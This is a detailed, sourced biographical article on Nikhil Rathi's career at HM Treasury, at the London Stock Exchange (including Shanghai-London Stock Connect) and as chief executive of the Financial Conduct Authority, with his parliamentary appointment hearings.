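# Nikhil Rathi: career from HM Treasury and the London Stock Exchange to chief executive of the Financial Conduct Authority

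## Education, the Treasury and Downing Street, 1997 to 2014: the official record

Nikhil Rathi (born 1979) is a British financial regulator and former civil servant who has led the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) since 1 October 2020. His current term runs to 30 September 2030, according to the Bank of England's biography page, *Nikhil Rathi*. The FCA, which began work on 1 April 2013, regulates how financial firms in the United Kingdom treat their customers and behave in markets. It is funded by fees from the firms it regulates, and HM Treasury, the finance ministry, appoints its chief executive. When the FCA announced Rathi's appointment in June 2020, it supervised about 60,000 firms and described its overall task as ensuring that financial markets function well. Its three operational objectives were to protect consumers, protect the integrity of the financial system and promote competition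 in consumers' interests.

Before the FCA, Rathi spent more than eleven years as a civil servant and six at the London Stock Exchange. The fullest source for his civil service years is UK Parliament's copy of the *Curriculum Vitae* he submitted in 2020 to the Treasury Committee, the House of Commons committee that questions people appointed to lead the FCA. It lists his posts without describing them, so it is good evidence of where he worked and when, but no evidence of how much he influenced decisions there. Evidence of his influence has to come from other people's accounts, which offer little.

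### Oxford and the first Treasury posts

Rathi went to school in Barrow-in-Furness, Cumbria, and started at St Anne's College, Oxford, in 1997. He took a first-class degree in politics, philosophy and economics, then a graduate degree (MPhil) in politics, and left in 2002.

Rathi explained his choice of the Treasury eighteen years later, at the hearing recorded in the Treasury Committee's *Appointment of Nikhil Rathi as Chief Executive of the Financial Conduct Authority* (2020). He told MPs that his parents had come to Britain in the 1970s with very little money and been warmly welcomed, that his family had taught him to give back to the community, and that he had joined the Treasury to do public service. He was answering an MP who had asked what incentives so young a regulator would have, so he had reason to emphasise public service, but nothing in his early career contradicts his account.

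He started in October 2002, aged 23, and remained a Treasury employee until May 2014. The CV has these posts:

| Dates | Post |
|---|---|
| October 2002 – August 2003 | Policy adviser, Euro Preparations Unit |
| August – December 2003 | Policy adviser, EU Coordination and Strategy |
| December 2003 – December 2004 | Private secretary to the managing director, Macroeconomic Policy and International Finance |
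| January – March 2005 | Head of Fiscal Policy Branch |
| March 2005 – May 2008 | Private secretary to the Prime Minister (on secondment) |
| May 2008 – November 2009 | Head of the Financial Stability Unit |
| November 2009 – April 2014 | Director, Financial Services Group |

Some published biographies shorten this history. Eastern Eye, a newspaper for British Asian readers, has him serving two prime ministers from 2005 to 2008 and then working for the Treasury from 2009 to 2014. This omits his first years in the department and the worst months of the banking crisis. Someone probably mistook the dates of his last Treasury post for those of his whole Treasury career. LCH, a clearing house on whose board he later sat, supports the longer version in its company biography, *Nikhil Rathi*, which credits him with senior Treasury positions "over an eleven-year period" before May 2014. That fits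 a start in 2002 and rules out one in 2009.

Rathi held four early posts in under two and a half years, two of them on European policy, and ran the Fiscal Policy Branch for about two months before moving to Downing Street. This was a generalist's training, which is relevant to how well the Treasury had prepared for a banking crisis.

### Private secretary at 10 Downing Street

A private secretary is a civil servant who runs part of a minister's office. Private secretaries decide which papers the minister needs to see and when, ask departments for advice, pass decisions back to them and record what happens in meetings. They have close access to decisions but no authority to make them. Senior officials also have private secretaries, and Rathi was private secretary to one from 2003 to 2004.

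Rathi was a private secretary to the Prime Minister for just over three years, first under Tony Blair and then, from June 2007, under Gordon Brown. The CV gives only the job title and dates, and LCH adds no detail about which policies he handled. Brown's first year in office included the run on the mortgage lender Northern Rock in September 2007 and its nationalisation the following February. Given his Treasury background, Rathi may well have worked on both, but this is a guess without a source.

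The secondment also settles when Rathi moved to the Financial Stability Unit. According to his CV, he moved in May 2008, after the Northern Rock affair and before the collapse of Lehman Brothers. He therefore had no part as head of the unit in the Treasury's handling of Northern Rock, the first British bank to fail in the crisis. At the 2020 hearing, the Conservative MP Harriett Baldwin teased him for moving in 2007 "with exquisite market timing", according to the Treasury Committee transcript, and he did not correct the year.

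### The Financial Stability Unit and the bank rescues

The Financial Stability Unit was the Treasury team that dealt with threats to the banking system as a whole. The National Audit Office's *Maintaining financial stability across the United Kingdom's banking system* (2009) sets out how the Treasury shared that work with two other bodies. The Treasury was responsible for the law and the structure of regulation, and the Chancellor of the Exchequer had to authorise any exceptional support. The Bank of England lent to banks that were short of cash. The Financial Services Authority (FSA), which the FCA later replaced as conduct regulator, supervised individual firms. The three bodies, which officials called the Tripartite Authorities, met in a Standing Committee, and Rathi was its secretary in 2008 and 2009. A committee secretary ordinarily prepares the agenda and papers and follows up on the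 members' decisions.

The authorities and MPs disagreed about how well the Standing Committee worked. In HM Treasury's *Financial stability and depositor protection*, a consultation paper from the crisis, the authorities held that the country had "the right fundamental arrangements", with clear roles for each body. The Treasury Committee (2009) complained that it was still unclear who oversaw risks to the whole system and who had executive authority in a crisis, and it dismissed the government's plans to reform the Standing Committee as "largely cosmetic". The MPs were criticising the design of the arrangement, which its secretary had to work within but for which he was hardly responsible.

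Rathi inherited a plan that the authorities had drawn up in March 2008, two months before he arrived. It listed their options for a bank in difficulty, from least to most severe. They could relax the regulatory requirements on the bank, arrange its sale to a stronger one, lend to it in an emergency, guarantee its deposits or other borrowing, lend on a larger scale with a Treasury indemnity, buy its shares, or take it into public ownership. The National Audit Office judged that the authorities' actions in 2008 broadly followed this list.

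The pressure peaked after Lehman Brothers failed in mid-September 2008. HBOS, the largest British mortgage lender, weakened so fast that on 16 September the Treasury considered telling it to close to new business unless it found a private rescuer. Lloyds TSB agreed to take it over that night. The Treasury used the emergency powers it had acquired for Northern Rock to deal with a smaller lender, Bradford & Bingley. In October the authorities carried out prepared plans to protect British depositors in failing Icelandic banks.

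By the last week of September the authorities had concluded that rescuing banks one at a time would not be enough. They considered two ways to make the whole system solvent. The state could buy the banks' bad assets, as the United States government had proposed, or investors or the state could recapitalise the banks by buying new shares in them, which would give the banks more capital to absorb losses. The authorities preferred recapitalisation because it was simpler and quicker, and the Treasury feared that a half-designed purchase scheme would unsettle markets further. On 8 October the Chancellor announced that £50 billion was available for recapitalisation and offered guarantees for up to £250 billion of bank borrowing. The Treasury invested £37 billion of the recapitalisation money in Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS) and Lloyds Banking Group.

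As part of the operation, the Bank of England lent secretly to HBOS from 1 October and to RBS from 7 October. Lending peaked at £25.4 billion to HBOS and £36.6 billion to RBS. The Treasury indemnified the Bank for up to £18 billion of this. The National Audit Office recorded that the Treasury did not notify Parliament beforehand, or even the chairs of the relevant committees in confidence, as its own procedures required. The Treasury defended this by saying the operation was too sensitive.

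A second round followed in January 2009. Its main element was the Asset Protection Scheme, under which the Treasury would insure banks against large losses on their existing loans and investments. The Treasury first agreed in principle to cover nearly £600 billion of assets. By November 2009, when Rathi left the unit, Lloyds had withdrawn and the figure had fallen to just over £280 billion.

The National Audit Office put the total support for banks at £850 billion, counting share purchases, loans, insurance and guarantees. No retail depositor in a bank operating in the UK had lost money. The auditors thought the support was justified but said it was too soon to judge whether it had been good value. In April 2009 the Treasury estimated that taxpayers would eventually lose between £20 billion and £50 billion.

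Only one source, the LCH biography, credits Rathi personally, describing him as head of the unit "overseeing a number of the UK's financial stability interventions". LCH was writing about one of its own directors, and it did not link him to any particular bank or scheme. The auditors described the actions of "the Treasury" and "the Authorities", and noted that the people working on bank support in September 2009 reported to the Treasury's second permanent secretary, an official well above the head of a unit. It is reasonable to conclude that Rathi managed the team at the centre of the crisis response, but the evidence does not show that he designed the October 2008 package or was responsible for the failure to inform Parliament.

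### "A bit of a backwater"

In 2020 Rathi spoke to the Treasury Committee about his Treasury role "in 2009". According to the transcript, he said that financial stability had been "a bit of a backwater at that time", and that this had probably contributed to some of the difficulties in the crisis. He said he and his colleagues had worked hard to put it at the centre of policy, and that he had "contributed heavily" to the framework that followed.

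Sharon White, a senior civil servant, led an official review of how the Treasury had managed its response to the financial crisis. According to the announcement, her team consulted more than 150 people and examined staffing, structure and management, but not whether the policies had worked.

 The HM Treasury notice also records that the review answered calls from the National Audit Office and from Parliament's Public Accounts Committee.

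Her findings fit the word Rathi used. According to a summary of the review on the blog Corporate Law and Governance (2012), the Treasury's capability was weak when the crisis began because of a widespread view that risks to the system had greatly diminished. City A.M.'s *Treasury: we were unprepared to deal with the financial crisis* reports that officials had recognised that Britain had no proper legal means of handling a failing bank, but did not pursue the point vigorously "as the risk of major financial instability was deemed to be low". The National Audit Office had reached the same conclusion in its earlier study of Northern Rock, which found that the authorities identified the gap in 2004 but did not treat it as a priority.

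The date is the least reliable part of the remark. Before Northern Rock, the Treasury's financial stability team consisted of one senior civil servant and 16 officials, according to the National Audit Office. It had around 20 people in February 2008 and just under 120 by May 2009, some of them on loan from accountancy firms. Mortgage Solutions (2012) gives a much lower figure, three staff when the crisis hit in September 2008, but took it from a newspaper, so the auditors' figures are more reliable. "Backwater" is therefore fair for 2007 and arguably for the small unit Rathi took over in May 2008. It cannot be right for 2009, when the unit was administering the largest bank support programme in modern British history. He was speaking from memory and probably confused the two periods.

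White's criticism of staffing is also relevant to Rathi's career. Most of the team that faced Northern Rock had no banking experience and had to "learn on the job", Bdaily (2012) reported, and White wanted deeper expertise in future. Rathi became head of the unit at 28, and his CV lists no earlier post in banking or financial regulation, although his work at Number 10 may have involved one or both. In this respect he was typical of Treasury officials at the time. However, a speaker in a parliamentary debate on the Parallel Parliament website quoted the review's finding that the Treasury used its experience of Northern Rock to resolve later failures, including Bradford & Bingley, "more quickly and decisively".

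Rathi also drew a lesson about groupthink. He told the Treasury Committee that people in finance tend to recruit others from backgrounds like their own, and that this had contributed to problems he "saw close up" in 2008 and 2009. White's review similarly recommended encouraging officials to challenge policy orthodoxies, according to Civil Service World's *Staff key to Treasury crisis response* (2012).

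### Director of the Financial Services Group

Rathi's last and longest Treasury post was director of the Financial Services Group. According to the FCA, he led the department's work on British financial services interests in the European Union and internationally. He also represented the UK from 2009 to 2014 on the EU Financial Services Committee, where senior officials from the member states discuss financial services policy and prepare for the political decisions their finance ministers take.

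The FCA announcement gives his start date as September 2009, but his CV gives November. November is the better date because the CV also has him leaving the Financial Stability Unit that month, which leaves no gap or overlap between the two posts. The Treasury Committee's 2020 report on his FCA appointment also gives November, though the committee had his CV and may have copied the date from it. Perhaps he took on some of the new duties in September before giving up the old ones.

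The EU rewrote much of its financial rulebook in these years, after the crisis, and the British representative must have had a good deal to negotiate. Yet neither the FCA nor LCH connects Rathi with a particular directive or agreement. The nearest thing to an outside witness is Anthony Browne, an MP who had run the British Bankers' Association from 2012 to 2017. According to the minutes in the Treasury Committee report, Browne declared in 2020 that he had held meetings with Rathi about international banking regulation. His declaration confirms the subject of some of Rathi's work, but not what position Rathi took or whether he was still at the Treasury when they met.

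The same gap affects Rathi's claim to have contributed heavily to the post-crisis framework, since he is the only person on record as making it. He was a director when Parliament passed the Financial Services Act 2012, which abolished the FSA, created the FCA and gave the Bank of England responsibility for financial stability. His seniority and closeness to the subject make the claim plausible, but the descriptions of his job put him on the European and international side.

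He gave up the directorship in April 2014 and joined the London Stock Exchange Group in May. MPs later pressed him on his independence from the Treasury because of his long career there.

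## The London Stock Exchange, 2014 to 2020: company announcements and market events

Rathi joined London Stock Exchange Group plc (LSEG), the listed parent company, in May 2014. From September 2015 to June 2020 he ran its wholly owned subsidiary London Stock Exchange plc (LSE plc), which operates the London exchange, but he never ran the group. Each company has its own chief executive, so "head of the London Stock Exchange" can mean either of two people.

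Most of the evidence for these six years comes from the companies' own announcements. These are reliable for dates and job titles and describe launches in detail, but companies seldom announce that a project has disappointed. Information about how projects turned out has to come from journalists and regulators, often years later.

### Rathi's posts in the group

Rathi started at London Stock Exchange Group (LSEG) as director of international development and chief of staff. On 29 September 2015 LSEG made him chief executive of London Stock Exchange plc with immediate effect, according to the company notice in Mondo Visione's *Nikhil Rathi Appointed CEO Of London Stock Exchange Plc* (2015). He succeeded Alexander Justham, who had held the post since June 2012 and had told the group earlier in 2015 that he was leaving. Rathi gave up the chief of staff role but kept international development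 and his seat on the group's executive committee. In the notice, LSEG's chief executive, Xavier Rolet, credited him with a key role in the group's strategy in China and India.

Rathi's job at LSE plc was smaller than the title suggests. In 2020 an MP asked him how many people he had managed, since the FCA had almost 4,000 staff. He told the Treasury Committee that LSE plc had about 500. Several hundred more people in the group's operations and technology teams worked for the exchange but weren't formally part of the company. The group was growing towards 5,000 people, so LSE plc employed roughly a tenth of them.

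Rathi cited his six years on the executive committee, which managed the whole group, as experience on a larger scale. The same MP suggested that he was not on LSEG's main board, and Rathi answered only that he had now left the company. The CV he gave UK Parliament lists directorships of LSE plc and the clearing house LCH Limited, but not of LSEG itself. He therefore helped run the group, but below board level.

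That board dealt with two corporate upheavals during the period. In 2016 LSEG agreed to merge with Deutsche Börse, the operator of the Frankfurt exchange, but the European Commission blocked the deal on competition grounds in March 2017. The second upheaval was a public dispute over Rolet. In October 2017 LSEG announced that he would leave by the end of 2018. A shareholder, The Children's Investment Master Fund, responded by demanding a general meeting to vote on the future of Rolet and the chairman, Donald Brydon. LSEG's *Directorate change* (2017) records that Rolet stepped down at the board's request on 29 November. Brydon said he would not seek re-election in 2019. The board chose its chief financial officer, David Warren, as interim chief executive, and David Schwimmer, a former Goldman Sachs banker, later took the permanent post. Rathi therefore worked under three group chief executives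 in six years. LSEG's statement on Rolet's departure does not mention Rathi.

### How Shanghai-London Stock Connect works

China is the best-documented part of Rathi's international work. LSEG began seeking Chinese business in 2014 with roadshows in Beijing and Hong Kong, according to *Stock connect spells new era of integration* (McNeice, 2018), an interview with Rathi in the state newspaper China Daily. In December 2016, six months after the Brexit referendum, Rathi joined the Chancellor, Philip Hammond, on a trade mission to China.

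The article credits Rathi's leadership with three successes: China's big banks had raised money in London, London had become the largest offshore centre for trading the Chinese currency, and the index company FTSE Russell had built a leading index of Chinese shares. Only the first was clearly the work of LSE plc, because currencies trade mostly between banks, not on a stock exchange, and FTSE Russell was a separate business within the group.

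The largest project was Shanghai-London Stock Connect, a scheme that lets a company listed in one of the two cities sell its shares to investors in the other. The shares stay in the home market, and investors abroad buy depositary receipts, which are securities that a bank issues against shares it holds. According to BOFIT (2019), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, the scheme is attractive because the two exchanges need no direct trading link and the time difference between them no longer matters.

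For a company listed in Shanghai, the process runs as follows:

1. The company places some of its shares with a depositary bank. They can be existing shares or new ones.
2. The bank holds the shares and issues global depositary receipts that represent them.
3. Investors in London buy the receipts. If the shares behind them are new, the company receives the money.
4. The receipts then trade on the London exchange, in London hours and usually in dollars.
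5. Approved brokers can convert one form into the other. A broker can buy shares in Shanghai, deliver them to the bank and receive new receipts to sell in London, or hand back receipts and sell the shares in Shanghai.

When receipts are cheaper than the shares, a broker can profit by buying receipts in London, converting them into shares and selling those in China. This narrows the price gap but also removes receipts from the London market. Chinese rules delay this outflow by banning conversion back into shares for the first 120 days after a listing, according to the London Stock Exchange's *Cross-border trading of GDRs*.

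The scheme was less generous in the other direction. The terms appear in CSRC and FCA's *The Shanghai-London Stock Connect* (2019), a joint announcement by the Chinese and British securities regulators:

| | Shanghai company selling in London | London company selling in Shanghai |
|---|---|---|
| Instrument | Global depositary receipt | Chinese depositary receipt |
| Shares behind it | New or existing | Existing only, at first |
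| Initial limit on cross-border flows | 300 billion yuan | 250 billion yuan |
| Companies using it by February 2026 | Six | None |

A British company could therefore find new shareholders in China but could not raise new capital there. It also needed a premium listing in London, a category that the FCA later abolished in its listing reforms under Rathi. It had few potential buyers because private investors in China needed at least 3 million yuan, about $433,000, to take part (Meyer, 2019, *Foreign Companies Can List on a Chinese Stock Exchange*, Fortune). These terms gave British companies little reason to be the first to list in China.

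### The launch and the results

Rathi argued in the September 2018 China Daily interview that the scheme would join "the fastest-growing capital market in the world" with the most international one, and that a streamlined regulatory process would open new investments to people in both. He expected it to start that year. The exchanges planned a launch for December, then postponed it at the last minute. Meyer attributed the delay partly to worries about Brexit and uncertainty over Chinese capital controls.

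Stock Connect finally opened on 17 June 2019. Huatai Securities, a Chinese broker already listed in Shanghai and Hong Kong, was the first company to use it, selling receipts worth $1.54 billion that represented about a tenth of its share capital. The official statements in Markets Media's *London-Shanghai Stock Connect Launches* show that the launch was a political occasion. Hammond and a Chinese vice premier opened trading on the day of formal economic talks between the two governments, and the Treasury described the scheme as the result of four years' work. More than 260 Shanghai companies were potentially eligible to follow Huatai. LSEG's comment came from its chairman, Don Robert, not from Rathi.

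A year later, at the Treasury Committee, an MP asked Rathi for an example of work he had done free of the Treasury's "tentacles". Rathi replied that the vast majority of his job had nothing to do with his old department, and mentioned running a large business, carrying out regulatory and operational change, and giving retail investors better access to the market. That may well describe most of his working days, but his best-known project depended on the Treasury throughout.

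In *Truly Global Positioning*, Bradley (2019), the exchange's head of sales, called early trading in Huatai "very encouraging" and expected more companies to follow. Five did, most recently Zhejiang Yongtai Technology in July 2023, according to Chen (2024) in *China-Europe stock connects get year-end push*. The total, including Huatai, was still six in July 2026, according to the *Third Country Auditor Registration Consultation Feedback Statement* (2026) from the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates UK auditors. Yicai's *China-UK Capital Market Connectivity Still Has Huge Potential, LSEG China President Says* (2026) gives a higher figure of 23 Chinese companies, but that covers the whole London exchange, not only Stock Connect. No British company had listed in China through the scheme by February 2026, according to Caixin's *U.K. Proposes Easing Audit Rules to Attract Chinese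 Listings* (2026).

The companies that came to London had raised a total of $6.6 billion by June 2025, according to *London seeks more Chinese listings as city battles IPO drought* (2025), a Bloomberg report published in Fortune. But trading in their receipts faded. An average of 241,553 Huatai shares changed hands in London each day in 2019. Pham (2024), in *The Forgotten UK-China Stock Connect Program Now Needs a Reboot*, used Bloomberg data and found no trades in the first five months of 2024. She also searched LSEG's three most recent annual reports and found no mention of Stock Connect, although the exchange had called it a "significant achievement" at the launch in June 2019.

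Most explanations for the poor results concern events after Rathi left. Relations between Britain and China worsened, and Chinese share prices fell by almost 40% from their 2021 peak. In 2023 Chinese regulators delayed new issues because, Pham reported, they feared that Chinese investors were buying many of the receipts only to convert them into shares and profit from the price difference.

Audit rules may have mattered too. In 2021–22 the FRC decided that Chinese auditing standards were not fully equivalent to international ones, and stopped accepting audits that used only the Chinese standards. Switzerland accepted them and attracted 17 companies. The FCA, by then under Rathi, was concerned that the British rule was driving companies elsewhere, according to the FRC's *Third Country Auditor Registration Consultation* (2026), though the FRC acknowledged that it had no empirical evidence that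 the rule explained the difference. Switzerland's success was also limited, since Chen found that receipts there often went weeks or months without a trade. The FRC has nevertheless relaxed its rule for Stock Connect companies at the British government's request. The change took effect on 1 September 2026 and is due to last two years (FRC, 2026).

Rathi deserves some credit for getting a complicated scheme through two governments, two regulators and two exchanges, but it is doubtful whether the scheme was worth the effort. Mike Werner, an analyst at the bank UBS, told Pham that the exchanges might not have gone ahead if they had foreseen how little demand there would be.

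### The outage of August 2019

Two months after the Stock Connect launch, the exchange had its longest outage in eight years. On 16 August 2019, trading in the FTSE 100 and FTSE 250, the indexes of the largest and mid-sized British companies, began at 9.40am instead of 8am. The fault affected hundreds of shares, worth $2.8 trillion in total, according to RTÉ's *LSE's FTSE stock market suffers longest outage in years*. It also delayed the order book for international receipts, where Huatai traded, according to the notice in Markets Media's *London Stock Exchange has longest outage since 2011*. Shares in smaller British companies traded normally.

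On the day, the exchange said only that it had a technical problem. In ITPro's *London Stock Exchange outage investigated as possible cyber attack*, an LSEG spokesperson later said that a software configuration fault had occurred after staff upgraded the system's functions, and denied that there had been a cyber attack. This is the company's own explanation, and it leaves out why testing did not catch the fault. A software problem had already delayed trading by an hour in June 2018, also during Rathi's tenure, Computer Weekly reported.

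Responsibility for the outage is hard to divide between LSE plc and the wider group. LSE plc ran the market that failed to open, so Rathi, as its chief executive, was answerable for the disruption to investors. But by his own description of the business, the technology staff belonged largely to the group. Chris Hughes of Bloomberg Opinion, whom Markets Media quoted, treated the outage as the end of Schwimmer's honeymoon as LSEG chief executive. None of these accounts blames Rathi personally or describes what he did that morning.

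### Adviser to the regulator

While he ran the exchange, Rathi also advised its regulator, the FCA. From 2015 to 2020 he sat on the Practitioner Panel, which covers the whole industry, and the Markets Practitioner Panel. Through these statutory panels, the FCA consults senior people from regulated firms on its policies and practices. Members are supposed to represent their sector and the industry as a whole, not their own employers.

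Rathi became chair of the FCA's Markets Practitioner Panel on 1 July 2019, according to the FCA's *New Chairs Financial Conduct Authority's Practitioner Panel and Markets Practitioner Panel announced*. His CV lists August, probably by mistake, because the Practitioner Panel's new chair started that month. The FCA's board agrees the choice of chairs and the Treasury approves it, so both had endorsed Rathi for a regulatory role a year before they needed a new chief executive.

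During five years on the panels, Rathi learned how the FCA made policy from the perspective of the firms that had to comply. He told the Treasury Committee that he had been "on the receiving end of rule making" and had sometimes doubted whether the rules achieved their purpose. Charles Randell, the FCA's chair, welcomed his appointment and said that Rathi had been closely involved in "guiding the FCA's development" through the panels, according to the FCA. Randell meant this as praise, but critics who thought the regulator was too close to industry could see it as a concern. The panels only advise the FCA, and their published membership does not show which decisions Rathi influenced.

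### Departure in June 2020

The Treasury announced on 22 June 2020 that Rathi would lead the FCA. LSEG replaced him the same day with an interim chief executive, Denzil Jenkins, its global head of compliance, who had once worked at the FCA. In the company's statement, in Mondo Visione's *London Stock Exchange Plc Appointments* (2020), Schwimmer thanked Rathi for having "broadened our international reach and driven innovation across our markets", but gave no figures or examples.

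According to his CV, Rathi's employment with the group ended in July 2020. He took over at the FCA on 1 October, having agreed to take no part in its decisions about LSEG for a period.

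## Appointment in 2020 and reappointment in 2025: what he told Parliament

The Treasury appointed Rathi to both his terms at the FCA. Under Schedule 1ZA to the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000*, it appoints the regulator's chair and chief executive. A new chief executive cannot start until he or she has appeared before the Treasury Committee or three months have passed since the appointment, whichever comes first. MPs can question the Treasury's choice and briefly delay the start by not holding a hearing, but they cannot reject the appointment. Since June 2021 the law has fixed each term at five years and limited a person to two appointments, so Rathi's present term should be his last.

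In 2020 the Chancellor, Rishi Sunak, promised that if the Treasury Committee recommended a Commons vote on Rathi, the government would make time for one and respect the result. The law did not give MPs this power. Sunak offered it in a letter, HM Treasury's *Appointment of Financial Conduct Authority Chief Executive* (2020). The committee did not ask for a vote. When Rathi came back in 2025, its chair, Meg Hillier, reminded him that it had no veto, according to the transcript *Reappointment of Nikhil Rathi as Chief Executive of the Financial Conduct Authority* (Treasury Committee, 2025).

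The committee judges appointees on professional competence and personal independence. Both times it agreed its report on the day of the hearing, so it had little chance to check anything new that Rathi told it. The hearings are good evidence of what he intended and how he answered his critics, but not of what the FCA later achieved.

### The 2020 appointment

The post became vacant in March 2020, when Andrew Bailey left to become governor of the Bank of England, Mortgage Solutions reported. Christopher Woolard ran the FCA as interim chief executive through the first months of the pandemic. The Treasury received 59 applications for the permanent job. On 22 June Sunak announced that he had chosen Rathi. He called him "the outstanding candidate" in HM Treasury's *Chief Executive of the Financial Conduct Authority* (2020). The salary was £455,000 a year with a 12% pension contribution and no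 bonus, according to the FCA.

Rathi was coming from a group that the FCA supervised, so he and the FCA's board agreed some restrictions. He would sell all his LSEG shares before he started on 1 October, and would take no part in supervisory or enforcement decisions about LSEG until 22 June 2021, a year after the announcement but less than nine months into the job. The published terms did not exclude him from making general rules for stock markets, which also affect LSEG. In written answers to MPs before the hearing, Rathi said that some of his past share awards could still be clawed back if he later proved personally responsible for negligence, fraud or serious misconduct at the group (Rathi, in *Questions from the Treasury Committee on the appointment of Nikhil Rathi*).

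### The hearing of July 2020

Rathi told the committee on 22 July that his highest priority was to transform the FCA. The regulator oversaw far too many firms to watch each one closely, and he wanted better data and technology to help supervisors spot growing problems and step in before customers lost money. He also wanted the FCA's best people to work on small firms as well as large ones. The FCA had paused work on a stronger duty of firms towards consumers because of the pandemic, and Rathi wanted to revive it. This later became the Consumer Duty, a set of rules requiring firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers.

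MPs complained that the FCA was slow, particularly in enforcement. Rathi defended some of the delay, saying that cases were complex, involved huge amounts of data and could end with someone losing their livelihood, so the FCA had to follow due process. But he suspected that past troubles had also made the organisation too cautious, with too many decisions going up to committees. He wanted senior staff to decide more for themselves and to take more legal risks. He told the Treasury Committee that if lawyers put the odds at 50-50, "that does not mean that you do not have a go".

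On diversity, Rathi cited an ethnicity pay gap at the FCA of roughly 28% and a staff survey in which about 77% felt comfortable being themselves at work. The one target he set himself was to raise the second figure "materially". He also warned financial firms that if their boards made no progress on diversity, the FCA might take this into account when deciding whether to approve senior appointments.

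He offered no figures or deadlines for the rest of his programme. Asked in writing how MPs should judge his performance, he named broad aims, such as the fair treatment of consumers and good relations with foreign regulators, and promised to discuss measurements later. This was reasonable for someone who had not yet started the job, but it left the committee with little to hold him to.

The hardest questions were about his independence. Harriett Baldwin, a former Treasury minister, asked what he thought the Treasury had got wrong in financial services since he left it. Rathi's main example was pension freedoms, the reforms that gave people more choice over how to draw their pension savings. He thought the government had introduced them "a little too quickly". He added that ministers could have acted sooner to control who may approve advertisements for investments. Baldwin then asked whether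 he would disagree with the Treasury in public, even without data to support him. He said he "would not hesitate" if a policy undermined the FCA's objectives.

Both criticisms were mild. They concerned timing, not the policies themselves, and the pension reforms were already several years old. Rathi could hardly have attacked the department that had just appointed him, but he promised MPs that he would be independent without demonstrating it in his answers.

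The Treasury Committee also asked about a partnership through which Rathi, his wife and his mother owned a buy-to-let property. He had not specifically declared it when he applied. He said they had chosen a partnership so that the family could use the property themselves if necessary, not to save tax, and that the FCA had found no conflict of interest. The committee said it would have been helpful to know more at the outset, but it was satisfied with his competence and independence and approved the appointment.

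MPs were less satisfied with the organisation he was about to run. In their report, they cited "ongoing concerns" about the FCA. The committee's chair, Mel Stride, ended the hearing by telling Rathi that when the regulator failed, it added to "the sum total of human misery".

### Reappointment and new priorities

Rachel Reeves, the Labour chancellor, reappointed Rathi on 10 April 2025 for a second term ending in September 2030. HM Treasury said in *Nikhil Rathi reappointed as Chief Executive of the Financial Conduct Authority* (2025) that the government wanted continuity while it changed regulation to encourage economic growth. Rathi believed he was the first FCA chief executive to get a second term. The Treasury Committee questioned him on 10 June and again found him competent and independent, as it reported in *Re-appointment of Nikhil Rathi as Chief Executive of the Financial Conduct Authority*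 (2025).

He gave MPs four priorities, which came from the five-year strategy the FCA had published in March:

- supporting growth and competitiveness
- helping consumers to manage their financial lives
- fighting financial crime
- being a smarter and more efficient regulator

Technology and consumers were central to what Rathi told Parliament in both 2020 and 2025. Growth was a higher priority in 2025 than in 2020, when his written answers put support for the economic recovery at the end of a list of aims. Diversity, which had been prominent in 2020, was not among his four priorities in 2025.

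Artificial intelligence came up as part of the FCA's support for innovation rather than as a separate priority. Baldwin asked about the sandbox, where firms test new products under the FCA's supervision and where the chip company Nvidia had just begun working with the regulator on AI. Firms had told her they worried that their intellectual property was not safe there. Rathi replied that cyber-security was the largest item in the FCA's spending on technology and change, and that firms could choose services in which they shared nothing with others. He had recently discussed AI with firms and the Information Commissioner, who regulates data protection. He said the rules held the firms back less than their own appetite for risk, doubts about customer demand and a shortage of skills.

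Hillier asked whether the FCA was getting too big to manage, since it was taking on regulation of payment systems and "buy now, pay later" credit. Rathi said it was not, but he announced that Sarah Pritchard, one of his executive directors, was becoming deputy chief executive that day. He wanted enough "leadership bandwidth" for the extra work, including more representation of the UK abroad. He and Pritchard had yet to divide their responsibilities, and he said he would avoid creating another layer of decision-making.

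He was more guarded about how long he would stay. In 2020 he had written that he intended to serve his full five years, and he did. In 2025 the committee asked the same question in writing, and Hillier pointed out that he had not answered it. He told her he intended to stay for "several more years" and expected to review the position with his board and the Chancellor in due course. Hillier remarked that some big jobs in the sector would come up in the next two or three years, but did not press him further. He was still chief executive on 30 November 2026, when he gave a speech on how well people manage their money (Rathi (2026), in *Financial capability in a digital age*).

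### The competitiveness objective

Rathi's language changed most on whether the FCA should have a legal duty to make British finance more competitive internationally. In 2020 the Conservative MP Felicity Buchan told him that many industry bodies wanted one. He replied that he had "never personally been a massive fan of it", although he had worked for an organisation that lobbied for it.

He gave two main reasons. With such an objective, people could challenge every decision the regulator made as harmful to competitiveness, which would complicate decision-making. Competitiveness also depends on much besides regulation, such as tax and the wider business environment. He thought the FCA would help the industry most by setting high standards and enforcing them well. Anthony Browne asked whether he feared that the objective was code for a return to the light-touch regulation that the 2008 crisis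 had discredited. Rathi said Britain would never go back to that, and that his concern was clarity.

By 2022 the government was planning a weaker version of the idea, a secondary objective. The regulator pursues a secondary objective only while carrying out its primary duties, whereas a primary one ranks equally with consumer protection. The Treasury Committee supported a secondary objective to promote long-term growth but opposed making competitiveness a primary one, according to Wired-Gov's *Treasury Committee publishes Government and regulator responses* (2022). Rathi took a similar position in a speech at Mansion House that October. He accepted a secondary mandate for growth but said a primary one "would clearly undermine our international standing", according to Global Relay's *FCA chief Nikhil Rathi puts down markers for regulator’s role*. He also recalled a challenge of the kind he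 had warned MPs about in 2020, when an insurer accused the FCA of harming the industry's competitiveness by going to court to clarify policyholders' rights (Alternative Credit Investor's *FCA chief says competitiveness should not compromise consumer protection* (2022)).

The secondary objective became law on 29 June 2023 (FCA, *secondary international competitiveness growth objective statement*). The FCA must, so far as reasonably possible, facilitate the international competitiveness of the UK economy, particularly financial services, and its growth in the medium to long term. It must also keep in line with relevant international standards. Less than four months later, Rathi urged industry, government and regulators to adopt a "growth mindset" (Rathi, 2023, *Collaborate to compete*).

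In HM Treasury's *Reappointment Letter to the Board of the Financial Conduct Authority* (2025), Reeves told Rathi that she expected the FCA to "fully embrace" the objective. He replied the same day that the FCA would "continue to embrace" it and mentioned about 50 proposals to support growth, but added that this must not come at the expense of consumer protection (Rathi (2025), in *Reappointment Letter to the Board of the Financial Conduct Authority*). Two months later he told the Treasury Committee that he was "enthusiastic about embracing" the objective.

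Rathi may have changed his mind. He accepted the secondary objective before it became law, and his speeches since have gone further than the law required. He had also secured his second term before the 2025 hearing, so he did not need to sound enthusiastic to get the job.

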